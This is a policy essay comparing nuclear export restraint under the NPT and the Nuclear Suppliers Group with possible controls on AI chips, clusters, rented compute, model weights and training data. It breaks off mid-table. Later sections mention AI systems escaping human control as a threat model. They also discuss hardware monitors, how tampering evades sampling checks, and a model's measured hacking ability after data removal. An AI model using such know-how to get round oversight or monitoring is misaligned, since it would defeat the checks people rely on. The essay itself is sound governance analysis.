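Most countries that cannot buy an enrichment plant have never tried to build a bomb, and many of their governments think suppliers are violating Article IV of the NPT. Under that article, all parties have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to help one another obtain it. A supplier that merely declines to sell a particular plant does not violate it. The political complaint is stronger than the legal one, because a self-selected group writes the rules and a few of its members sell the fuel that most other countries have to buy.

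### The complaint

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, regularly makes this case at NPT meetings. Its members that joined the treaty gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors, and they say that suppliers owe them training, research and material support "without discrimination". In a 2024 working paper, they called restrictions on peaceful transfers "inconsistent" with Article IV. They also argue that the treaty requires only full-scope safeguards, so suppliers should not demand more as a condition of cooperation. They would prefer universal agreements that every state helps to negotiate. Maletta and colleagues report that many developing countries regard the suppliers' group as a "cartel", the label that French officials had worried about in 1974.

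The exemption for India made the complaint harder to answer, because a country that had refused to join the treaty could now buy reactors on easier terms than the group's rules allowed. Some members sympathise with the critics. South Africa often speaks of balancing the treaty's aims, and Brazil objects to making nuclear safety and security measures a condition of technical cooperation.

### What Article IV obliges a supplier to do

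A right to build an enrichment plant is different from a right to have someone sell you one. Article IV supports the right to build one fairly well, because it protects the "production" of nuclear energy as well as its use, and the treaty bans no stage of the fuel cycle. Export restraint leaves that right intact. Brazil, an NPT member, enriches uranium under inspection, although suppliers once refused it the technology.

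The second claim depends on a duty to sell, which the article does not create. Parties undertake to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange", and a government that sells reactors, fuel and training but not centrifuges can reasonably say that it does so. The article also makes the right subject to the treaty's first two articles, in which the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb and the others promise not to seek it. The critics are correct that the treaty does not require an Additional Protocol, but its export clause sets a minimum, and a supplier may ask for more.

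The words "without discrimination" are the most awkward for suppliers. The treaty uses them to describe the right to develop nuclear energy, while the Movement applies them to access to other countries' technology. Even on the narrower reading, the group's practice looks unequal, because every buyer without nuclear weapons must now meet the 2011 criteria, which countries that already had plants never had to meet.

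France and the United States have offered different limits on the right. In a 2004 working paper, France argued that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items. It added that the group might need to rebalance its rules so that those on non-sensitive equipment were not "unduly stringent". At the 2005 review conference, Christopher Ford of the State Department set out the American view that access is conditional and that a supplier may first assess whether the buyer's activities fit the treaty's non-proliferation aims.

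Under the French reading, buyers would know in advance that they could expect reactors but not centrifuges, but the treaty never separates sensitive items from the rest. The American reading fits the text better because it depends on the buyer's purpose. However, it lets the seller judge that purpose, and a seller that wants to refuse can always cite doubts about it. The 2011 rules single out two technologies, as France did, and leave the final decision to each supplier, as the United States wanted. They also call qualifying states "eligible" for enrichment technology, which concedes more than the French reading required.

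The treaty's parties have come close to endorsing the group's work. In its final document, the 2010 review conference encouraged them to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" when writing their own export controls. The document did not name the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a critic could object that rules agreed among 46 governments are not multilateral enough. But the recommendation makes it hard to argue that supplier guidelines violate the treaty in principle.

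### Does the group protect a fuel business?

Four companies sell nearly all of the world's commercial enrichment: Russia's Rosatom, Urenco, France's Orano (formerly Areva) and China's CNNC. Governments own all or most of each company, and every one of those governments belongs to the group. These companies lose a customer when a country builds its own plant. Kissinger's advisers thought in 1974 that this gave France a reason to cooperate.

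The sellers therefore gain from scarcity, but a rough calculation suggests that their customers do not lose much. If enrichment cost $200 per separative work unit (SWU), the operator of a large reactor that needs 146,000 SWU a year would pay about $29 million for it. The reactor would generate about 8 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so enrichment would cost just under 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If scarcity were responsible for half the price, it would add less than 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A country with a few reactors would probably spend more than this extra amount if it built a small enrichment plant of its own.

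The profit motive also doesn't explain well what the suppliers refuse to sell, or to whom. The group is as wary of selling reprocessing plants as enrichment plants, although French officials admitted in the 1970s that there was little money in reprocessing. Some suppliers have even equipped their competitors, as Russia did in China and Urenco in France. Both buyers already had nuclear weapons, which suggests that security is the main motive. That will hardly comfort a country that gave up nuclear weapons and gets worse terms than the countries that kept them.

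Most of the group's 48 members buy enrichment and have no interest in making it expensive. Any member can block a change under the consensus rule, a protection that buyers outside the group lack. Several members used this power to loosen the 2011 criteria before accepting them.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a stronger commercial objection to restraint than price. The United States stopped supplying reactor fuel to Argentina and South Africa for political reasons, and a government that remembers this may want to make its own fuel, even at a loss. The fuel bank that the IAEA's board approved in 2010 partly addresses this worry, but it does little to reassure a country that doubts whether the major powers would let it draw on the bank in a crisis.

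### China takes the complaint to the General Assembly

China, a member of the group, has given the critics a new way to press their case. It sponsored the 2021 UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, which reaffirmed states' right to peaceful technology and expressed concern about "undue" export restrictions. New versions followed in 2022 and 2024. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so these did not change suppliers' obligations.

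| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Support rose by 27 votes in three years while the number of opponents stayed the same. Abstentions fell by only eight, so most of the net gain came from higher turnout. China had worked for the increase, and at a summit in Beijing in September 2024, 53 African countries signed a declaration committing them to support the resolution.

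The group's members split over the three resolutions. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted with China each time, and Mexico abstained. Between 2022 and 2024, Brazil moved from abstaining to voting in favour, and Argentina from abstaining to voting against. Of the non-members that have declared they follow the group's guidelines, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates supported all three resolutions, while India abstained.

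The resolutions became harsher toward supplier governments but milder toward the groups that coordinate export controls. The first two said that undue restrictions "persist", while the third said they were "increasing" and condemned unilateral measures that violate international law. But the 2022 text said the groups should be "open to participation by all states", while the 2024 text said only that they should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". By then, China had also dropped its call for the General Assembly to negotiate a universal system.

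Opponents replied that export controls build the trust that makes peaceful trade possible. By 2024 they also said openly that China's real grievance was the American ban on selling it advanced chips and chip-making equipment. They argued that China had invited such controls with its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which its civilian industry and armed forces share technology.

The timing supports their account of China's motives, and so does China's record. China has opposed India's membership in the group while asking at the UN for openness to all. But China's motives don't explain why more than a hundred governments voted with it. Saudi Arabia, for example, told the UN in 2022 that it opposed agreements outside the NPT that hindered developing countries' access to technology.

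The votes also don't measure opposition to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in particular, because the resolutions cover chemical and biological technology too, and governments had different complaints. Cuba and Iran used the debate to attack American and European sanctions. Arguments over access to vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic had already made the debate over biological technology bitter.

The Assembly adopted a fourth version of the resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. The text urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), which reported on the earlier committee vote. Suppliers could accept that sentence, since they say their controls are consistent with those obligations. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who linked the resolution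 to artificial intelligence and the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries, and warned against building a "technological iron curtain".

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members could have settled some of this at their review conference in New York, but it ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for reasons other than the dispute over export controls. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence in the eight-page draft declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the magazine that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw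 that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward.

It was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the members disagreed over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Members also disagreed deeply in 2022 about how to balance peaceful use, export controls and stricter inspections. The 2010 document is therefore the last one the members agreed on, and its sentence about guidelines remains their most recent joint advice on export controls.

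The argument about Iran still touched on Article IV. Iran and some other states stressed that two nuclear-armed countries had bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards. Many governments, including Western ones, wanted the conference to express concern about the agency board's finding that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. Such a finding gives suppliers good reason to refuse a sale, but it does not by itself make an attack lawful. Governments that already distrust the suppliers may not separate the two questions.

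### How much trade has restraint cost?

Suppliers say they refuse very little, and the EU's published totals are consistent with that. But those totals leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal, and enrichment plants are the kind of purchase a government would not bother to request.

The best-documented refusals mostly affected countries that could not invoke Article IV at the time. Pakistan, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were all outside the NPT when suppliers denied them plants or fuel. South Korea is the clearest example of a treaty member that lost a plant it had already contracted to buy under safeguards, but it was also running a secret weapons programme.

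For nuclear power in general, the losses look small. Maletta and colleagues cite several studies of why only some countries succeed in building a nuclear power industry. The explanations in these studies tend to be domestic politics, economics and shocks such as accidents, with little attention to export controls. Much of what developing countries want from nuclear science, such as radiation therapy, crop breeding and insect control, also has little to do with the fuel cycle. The IAEA helps with all of these and does not explicitly make full-scope safeguards a condition of its help.

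Suppliers also argue that predictable rules increase trade, because a government sells more readily when it trusts the buyer's assurances. Canada's experience fits this, since India's misuse of one Canadian reactor ended nuclear trade between the two countries for decades. Recent research has also found that countries with export controls trade more in high-technology goods, but this is weaker evidence, because the trade may come first and give countries a reason to adopt controls.

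### Why perceived unfairness still matters

Suppliers depend on help that the treaty does not require other countries to give. They want more states to adopt the Additional Protocol, license their own exports and investigate companies that place suspicious orders. A government that resents the suppliers' rules can withhold this help. Khan's network worked through Malaysia and Dubai, where suppliers needed the cooperation of governments outside the group.

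Resentment could do the most damage when it leads states to resist the Additional Protocol. Egypt told the UN in 2022 that it rejects making the Protocol a condition of peaceful cooperation. Brazil calls the Protocol unfair partly because the nuclear-weapon states have done so little to disarm. Both positions leave inspectors less able to look for undeclared nuclear work. It is hard to know how far unfairness is the real reason for these objections, since Brazil's government also disliked the cost, and a state with something to hide could make the same complaint.

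UN votes are a poor guide to how governments behave. The United Arab Emirates supported China's first three resolutions even though it has adopted the Additional Protocol and promised not to enrich. South Africa and Kazakhstan voted the same way and remain in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The harm from resentment is probably less visible, as when a parliament delays ratifying an Additional Protocol or a finance ministry turns down a request for more customs inspectors. At the end of 2024, 13 countries had signed an Additional Protocol without bringing it into force. Some may simply be slow, but suppliers have little except goodwill to offer them for moving faster.

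## Which AI components could be withheld in the same way?

Nuclear suppliers could sell reactors while withholding enrichment and reprocessing because the dangerous steps took place in separate plants that few companies could build. AI has no such obvious dividing line. Its suppliers could withhold any of several components, from chipmaking machines to the finished model, but none matches an enrichment plant in every respect.

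### Five tests from the nuclear record

The nuclear cases suggest five questions to ask about a component:

1. Is it necessary for the dangerous use? A state with neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing plant has to buy or steal the material for a bomb.
2. Do few suppliers make it? One French decision stopped Pakistan's reprocessing plant, but its centrifuge parts came from many manufacturers.
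3. Can other governments see a transfer? A reprocessing plant takes years and many foreign engineers to build. Urenco's centrifuge designs left the Netherlands with one employee of a subcontractor.
4. Is it slow to copy? Iran began buying centrifuge drawings and parts from Khan's network in 1987 but did not run centrifuges on an industrial scale until the 2000s.
5. Can benign use go on without it? Most countries with power reactors buy their fuel and have no enrichment plant.

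Enrichment plants do well on these tests overall, but they are weaker on the fourth if Scott Kemp is right that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge.

The first test is harder to apply to AI, because AI could be dangerous in several ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, states that seek military dominance, and AI systems that escape human control. A terrorist only needs to run a capable model, but building a model more powerful than any existing one requires training, which takes far more compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips). Withholding a component that is essential for training may therefore do little to limit how a model is used once it has been trained.

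| Component | Necessary for danger? | Few makers? | Transfers visible? | Slow to copy? | Benign use without it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant, for comparison | Yes, unless the state reprocesses | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Suppliers have withheld it |
| Chipmaking machines | For making new chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with bought chips | Good candidate |
| High-bandwidth memory | For leading AI chips | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, with bought chips | Useful alongside the machines |
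| AI chips | Yes, in large numbers for training | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only by renting | Limit quantities |
| Large computing clusters | For training frontier models | Fairly few | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Good candidate |
| Remote access to compute | Only for those without chips | Fairly few | To the provider | Does not apply | Often not | Supervise instead |
| Weights of frontier models | Until an equal model is public | Yes | No | No | Yes, through hosting | Withhold from the start |
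| Training methods | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Poor candidate |
| Hazardous training data | Helpful, not essential | Depends on the data | No | No | Yes | Remove, but expect little |
| Software for acting alone | Often | No | No | No | No | Poor candidate |

### Chipmaking machines and memory

Hardware is generally easier to control than anything stored as a file. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of 20 proposed controls, gives three reasons. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, suppliers can deny access to chips, and officials can count the operations a chip performs. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to detect, withhold and measure.

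Chipmaking machines are the closest AI equivalent of enrichment plants. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. The machines are enormous, and customers rely on ASML's engineers to install and maintain them. A country without one can still import chips, much as a country without centrifuges can import reactor fuel. But withholding the machines affects only future production, not the chips a country already has.

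High-bandwidth memory is a less clear case. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Two South Korean companies and one American company have long made nearly all of it. But the stacks are small, and a manufacturer can ship them already attached to a processor, so controls on memory sold separately achieve little without controls on finished chips. Memory controls matter most against a country that can design and make its own processors but not the memory they need.

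### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. They argue that chips and enriched uranium are both difficult to produce, and that quantity matters because more fissile material can give a bomb a larger yield and more compute makes a model more capable. They report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

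Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the nuclear dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, a count he credits to a 2019 work by Doyle. The AI suppliers are also concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments could act together.

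Belfield's comparison makes AI look easier to control than it is. Dual-use goods are the most ordinary items in the nuclear trade, and suppliers never managed to withhold them completely. They did withhold whole plants, where the number of suppliers is much closer to that in AI, since four companies sell nearly all commercial enrichment. Belfield's count also covers hardware but not the models trained on it. Still, it suggests that governments could watch orders for AI chips more easily than they watched Khan's orders for metals and machine tools.

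A bigger problem for the uranium analogy is that the same chips serve both harmful and beneficial uses. Power reactors don't need weapons-grade uranium, so a supplier can refuse to sell it without shutting down any power stations. But a chip that can help train a model to attack computer networks can also help train one to translate documents or look for new drugs. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Controls on them would not affect phones and laptops, but would affect nearly everyone who wants to build advanced AI.

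A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the work without being used up. The product is the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The same chips then run the model for its users, so refusing to sell them is like refusing a country both the centrifuge and the reactor.

For suppliers, chips have two advantages over nuclear equipment. They go out of date within a few years, so buyers cannot easily stockpile them and must keep buying more, as Belfield points out. Manufacturers can also build controls into them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that check their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, or that stop working unless the supplier renews its authorisation. But some of the more ambitious controls are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters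 that securely count a chip's operations, and another four years to get enough of them into use. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated.

Smuggling is the other weakness. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. A few smuggled chips matter less than a few smuggled kilograms of plutonium, because training a leading model takes very many chips. It therefore makes more sense for suppliers to limit how many chips a suspect buyer can accumulate than to try to block every one.

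### Large clusters and rented compute

Chips in those numbers are found in clusters. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A site that size is hard to hide because its buildings are visible in satellite images and its heat shows up on infrared cameras. Finding out what the computers are doing is harder. AI training can't be distinguished from a climate simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

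A country denied large computing clusters could still use AI by running existing models on smaller clusters. Withholding large clusters is therefore a good way to keep a country from developing a new and more powerful model, but it would do little to prevent misuse of an existing one.

Remote access is harder to judge. A customer who rents compute never takes possession of the chips, and the provider can end the arrangement at any time. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. In one set of tests, software that examined signals such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work, and a customer who reaches one provider's limit can split the job among several.

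Renting compute resembles buying enrichment as a service. However, an enrichment company can measure whether the uranium it delivers is enriched to 4% or 90%, while a compute provider may not know what its customer has trained. The customer can also download the finished weights before anyone objects, and by then it is too late to cut off access. Since so many harmless businesses depend on rented compute, supervising large customers seems better than refusing to serve whole countries.

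### Weights, methods and software

Weights are the most dangerous component to lose and one of the easiest to withhold at first. Few developers have the most capable models, and customers can use a model without having its weights. But weights are files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them easily and pass them on undetected. Khan still had to build thousands of centrifuges after he took the designs home, whereas someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

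Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security features for AI chips, write that an attacker would have to tamper with many chips to break rules on training, but might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping weights safe from another superpower's spies is implausible without crippling the companies involved. They propose protecting them from terrorists and insiders instead, and worry most about publication, after which the weights are "irreversibly proliferated". A developer that might want to withhold a model's weights therefore has to decide before releasing them.

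Training methods are even harder to withhold, because researchers publish them and take what they know to new jobs and countries. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that expelling them would send their talent abroad. Secrecy may protect a particular method for a while, but rivals who know that something works have a strong reason to look for it, as with laser enrichment.

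The software that lets models act on their own is the worst candidate for withholding. It is usually an ordinary program that lets a model run commands, look at the results and try again. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, ran most tests of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model inside Claude Code, a program made by its American competitor Anthropic. If one company's software works with another's model, withholding that software would do little to stop a determined user. It would also take away the tool that makes models useful for everyday programming.

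Suppliers could withhold some hazardous training data, but not material that is already all over the internet. Biologists do not openly share the protocols for making various biological weapons, and an AI laboratory could likewise keep such data out of a model. A supplier gains more by withholding data when less of it is public.

### How quickly would others catch up?

A developer can keep its own weights secret, but its competitors may publish theirs. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. He took each open model's score and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

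Other measures give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests may measure ability better, because developers can prepare a model for public test questions. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

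Even if nobody steals the weights, withholding them therefore seems to delay public downloads of a comparable model by roughly three to ten months. Supplier restraint probably delayed persistent nuclear programmes by about two to five years.

Falling costs shorten the delay further. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). A summary of the Epoch report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), calculates that the cost of reaching a given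 score has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. Most of the saving must therefore come from better models and software, which chip controls do not directly restrict.

If that rate continued, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Nuclear suppliers never faced such a decline. Centrifuges have improved, but enriching the uranium for a simple bomb takes as much separative work as it always has. A compute limit that prevents some dangerous use this year may not prevent it next year.

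Hardware requirements fall too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

These figures are the cost of matching what already exists, but the cost of being first keeps rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Withholding chips and clusters could therefore keep a country behind the leaders for as long as suppliers continue, but it could do much less to stop that country from eventually reaching a given level of ability.

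Tabarrok thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the leaders' own models are becoming cheaper as well as better. That may be true commercially, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since a model that can break into a hospital's network is still dangerous when a better one exists. The better model might help the hospital defend itself, but only if the hospital uses it in time.

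### What suppliers can share while withholding

Hosted access is the closest AI equivalent to selling reactor fuel without the enrichment plant. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, and customers send requests and receive answers without ever holding the weights. The supplier can refuse dangerous requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Customers can still use the model for most benign purposes.

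The arrangement has the same political weakness as imported fuel. A government may not want its hospitals and ministries to depend on a foreign company's servers.

Hosting also uses up the supplier's chips. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, points out that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's machines, since other companies could then host it. Chip controls might therefore have the unwanted side effect of giving developers more reason to release their weights when they cannot get enough chips to serve their customers. Moonshot had published weights before, so the shortage was at most one of its motives.

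Suppliers could also share narrow models. A model trained only to forecast the weather or read X-rays has little general ability to redirect, so its developer can publish the weights with less worry. Such models would provide some of what poorer countries want from AI, though not a general assistant or a coding model. A narrow model can still be dangerous. One built only to design proteins might help a weapons maker more than a chatbot would, just as CIRUS, a research reactor, produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test.

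### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A third option is to publish a general model after removing dangerous material from its training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026.

Moonshot noticed during development that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier's account of the announcement, the ability came from security material in the general data for one stage of training and from security tasks in a later stage, in which the model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

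It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the working program, and had three attempts to take control of it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other models.

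| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still improved on its predecessor by 47.7 percentage points, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained with the data left in. Most of the improvement in hacking evidently came from training that Moonshot wanted to keep. Reactor fuel presents a similar difficulty, since enriching uranium to 4% already takes about two-thirds of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Training a model to be very good at programming likewise teaches it much of what it needs for hacking.

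After the data removal, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept enough benign ability that people would want to use it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that an independent index placed it ahead of several leading closed models. These scores do not show how much general ability was lost in the removal, because they include no version trained on the full data.

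The removal may also be reversible, because anyone with the weights can train the model further and much security material is public. Retraining takes skill and compute, so the removal would still stop some casual users, but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Filtering might work better for biological weapons, where more of the crucial material is unpublished and training on ordinary science may supply less of the skill. The Kimi results don't test this, because they concern only hacking.

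Moonshot justified the release by saying that open models should not push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The three-month rule gives defenders some time to prepare but sets no upper limit on hacking ability. If closed models keep improving, open ones can follow three months later without breaking the rule.

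Moonshot's restraint also did little to limit what an attacker could download, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the same test. Nuclear exporters had the same problem with less strict competitors before the Zangger Committee was formed.

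## Could AI supplier states run a similar group?

The states that make advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines could probably run a similar group. There are few of them, most are American allies, and several already control the same exports. A group that included China could agree on much less, because China is both a leading supplier of AI models and the main target of American chip controls. Neither kind of group exists yet, so each government applies its own rules.

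### What is in force in December 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan began requiring export licences for more of their chipmaking machines in 2023, and the Dutch government has never let ASML export its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The three governments coordinated these steps in private talks and have no joint guidelines like those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

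In January 2025, under the departing Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, issued a much broader rule. The *AI Diffusion Rule* let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely and limited the quantity most other countries could buy, while China and other states under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. It also put model weights under export control for the first time, requiring a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

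According to GAO, Congress's auditor, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later. On 19 November, BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on weights.

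The November rule also closed a gap in the chip controls. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in another country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold such access.

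Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore affects customers far too small to train a frontier model.

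Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers based in the United States.

The US government still wants to sell AI widely. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. BIS (2026) repeated that aim when it announced the November rule. The government also allows some sales to China, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

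China published a draft of its own controls on 16 October 2026. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of the 40 technologies it adds are in AI. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code. It would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or a place in the world's top ten. The draft also covers sales of companies. In April, Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore.

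Customers abroad could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have done so.

| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
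|---|---|
| American licences for advanced chips to China | In force since 2022, amended often |
| American diffusion rule, including weights | Never enforced, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| American licences for chips in data centres serving Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Dutch and Japanese licences for chipmaking machines | In force |
| Chinese controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, with registration already compulsory |

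China proposed a licence requirement for models, using the same figure of 10²⁶ operations as the US requirement for weights. A month later, the United States dropped its requirement.

### What the proposals ask of buyers

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which he describes as an NPT for AI. A state could import the most advanced chips only if a new International AI Agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The state's developers would have to give notice of large training runs, protect their model weights, let auditors see how they use their data centres, and submit the models for testing before release. In return, the state would get chips, and the agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy.

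He would build the system in stages. Suppliers would first give every advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a register. They would then track chips from owner to owner and audit a random sample. Later, they would add controls to the hardware. Access to chips would depend on the agency's certificate only in the final stage.

Like the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards, the agreement makes supply conditional on what happens throughout a country. It is also useful only to the extent that AI developers need the chips. Algorithms are already improving fast, and Belfield acknowledges that his case weakens if they improve greatly or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

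Aarne and Petrie propose building part of the inspection into the hardware. Each AI chip would have a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove what the chip had been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Buyers would give up some control over their hardware, but they could show they were keeping their promises. An international body would approve the design, station staff in the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Both blocs would still have to trust the case around the processors.

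The body would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and test them thoroughly. If someone had tampered with n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63% for 1,000 devices and over 99.99% for 10,000, but only 0.1% for a single device. Sampling would therefore enforce limits on training much better than it would protect model weights, because evading the limits takes thousands of altered chips, while a single altered chip might expose the weights.

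### The nuclear rules in AI terms

| Nuclear rule | AI version | Nearest thing today |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | Chipmaking machines, large clusters and unpublished frontier weights | Separate national lists |
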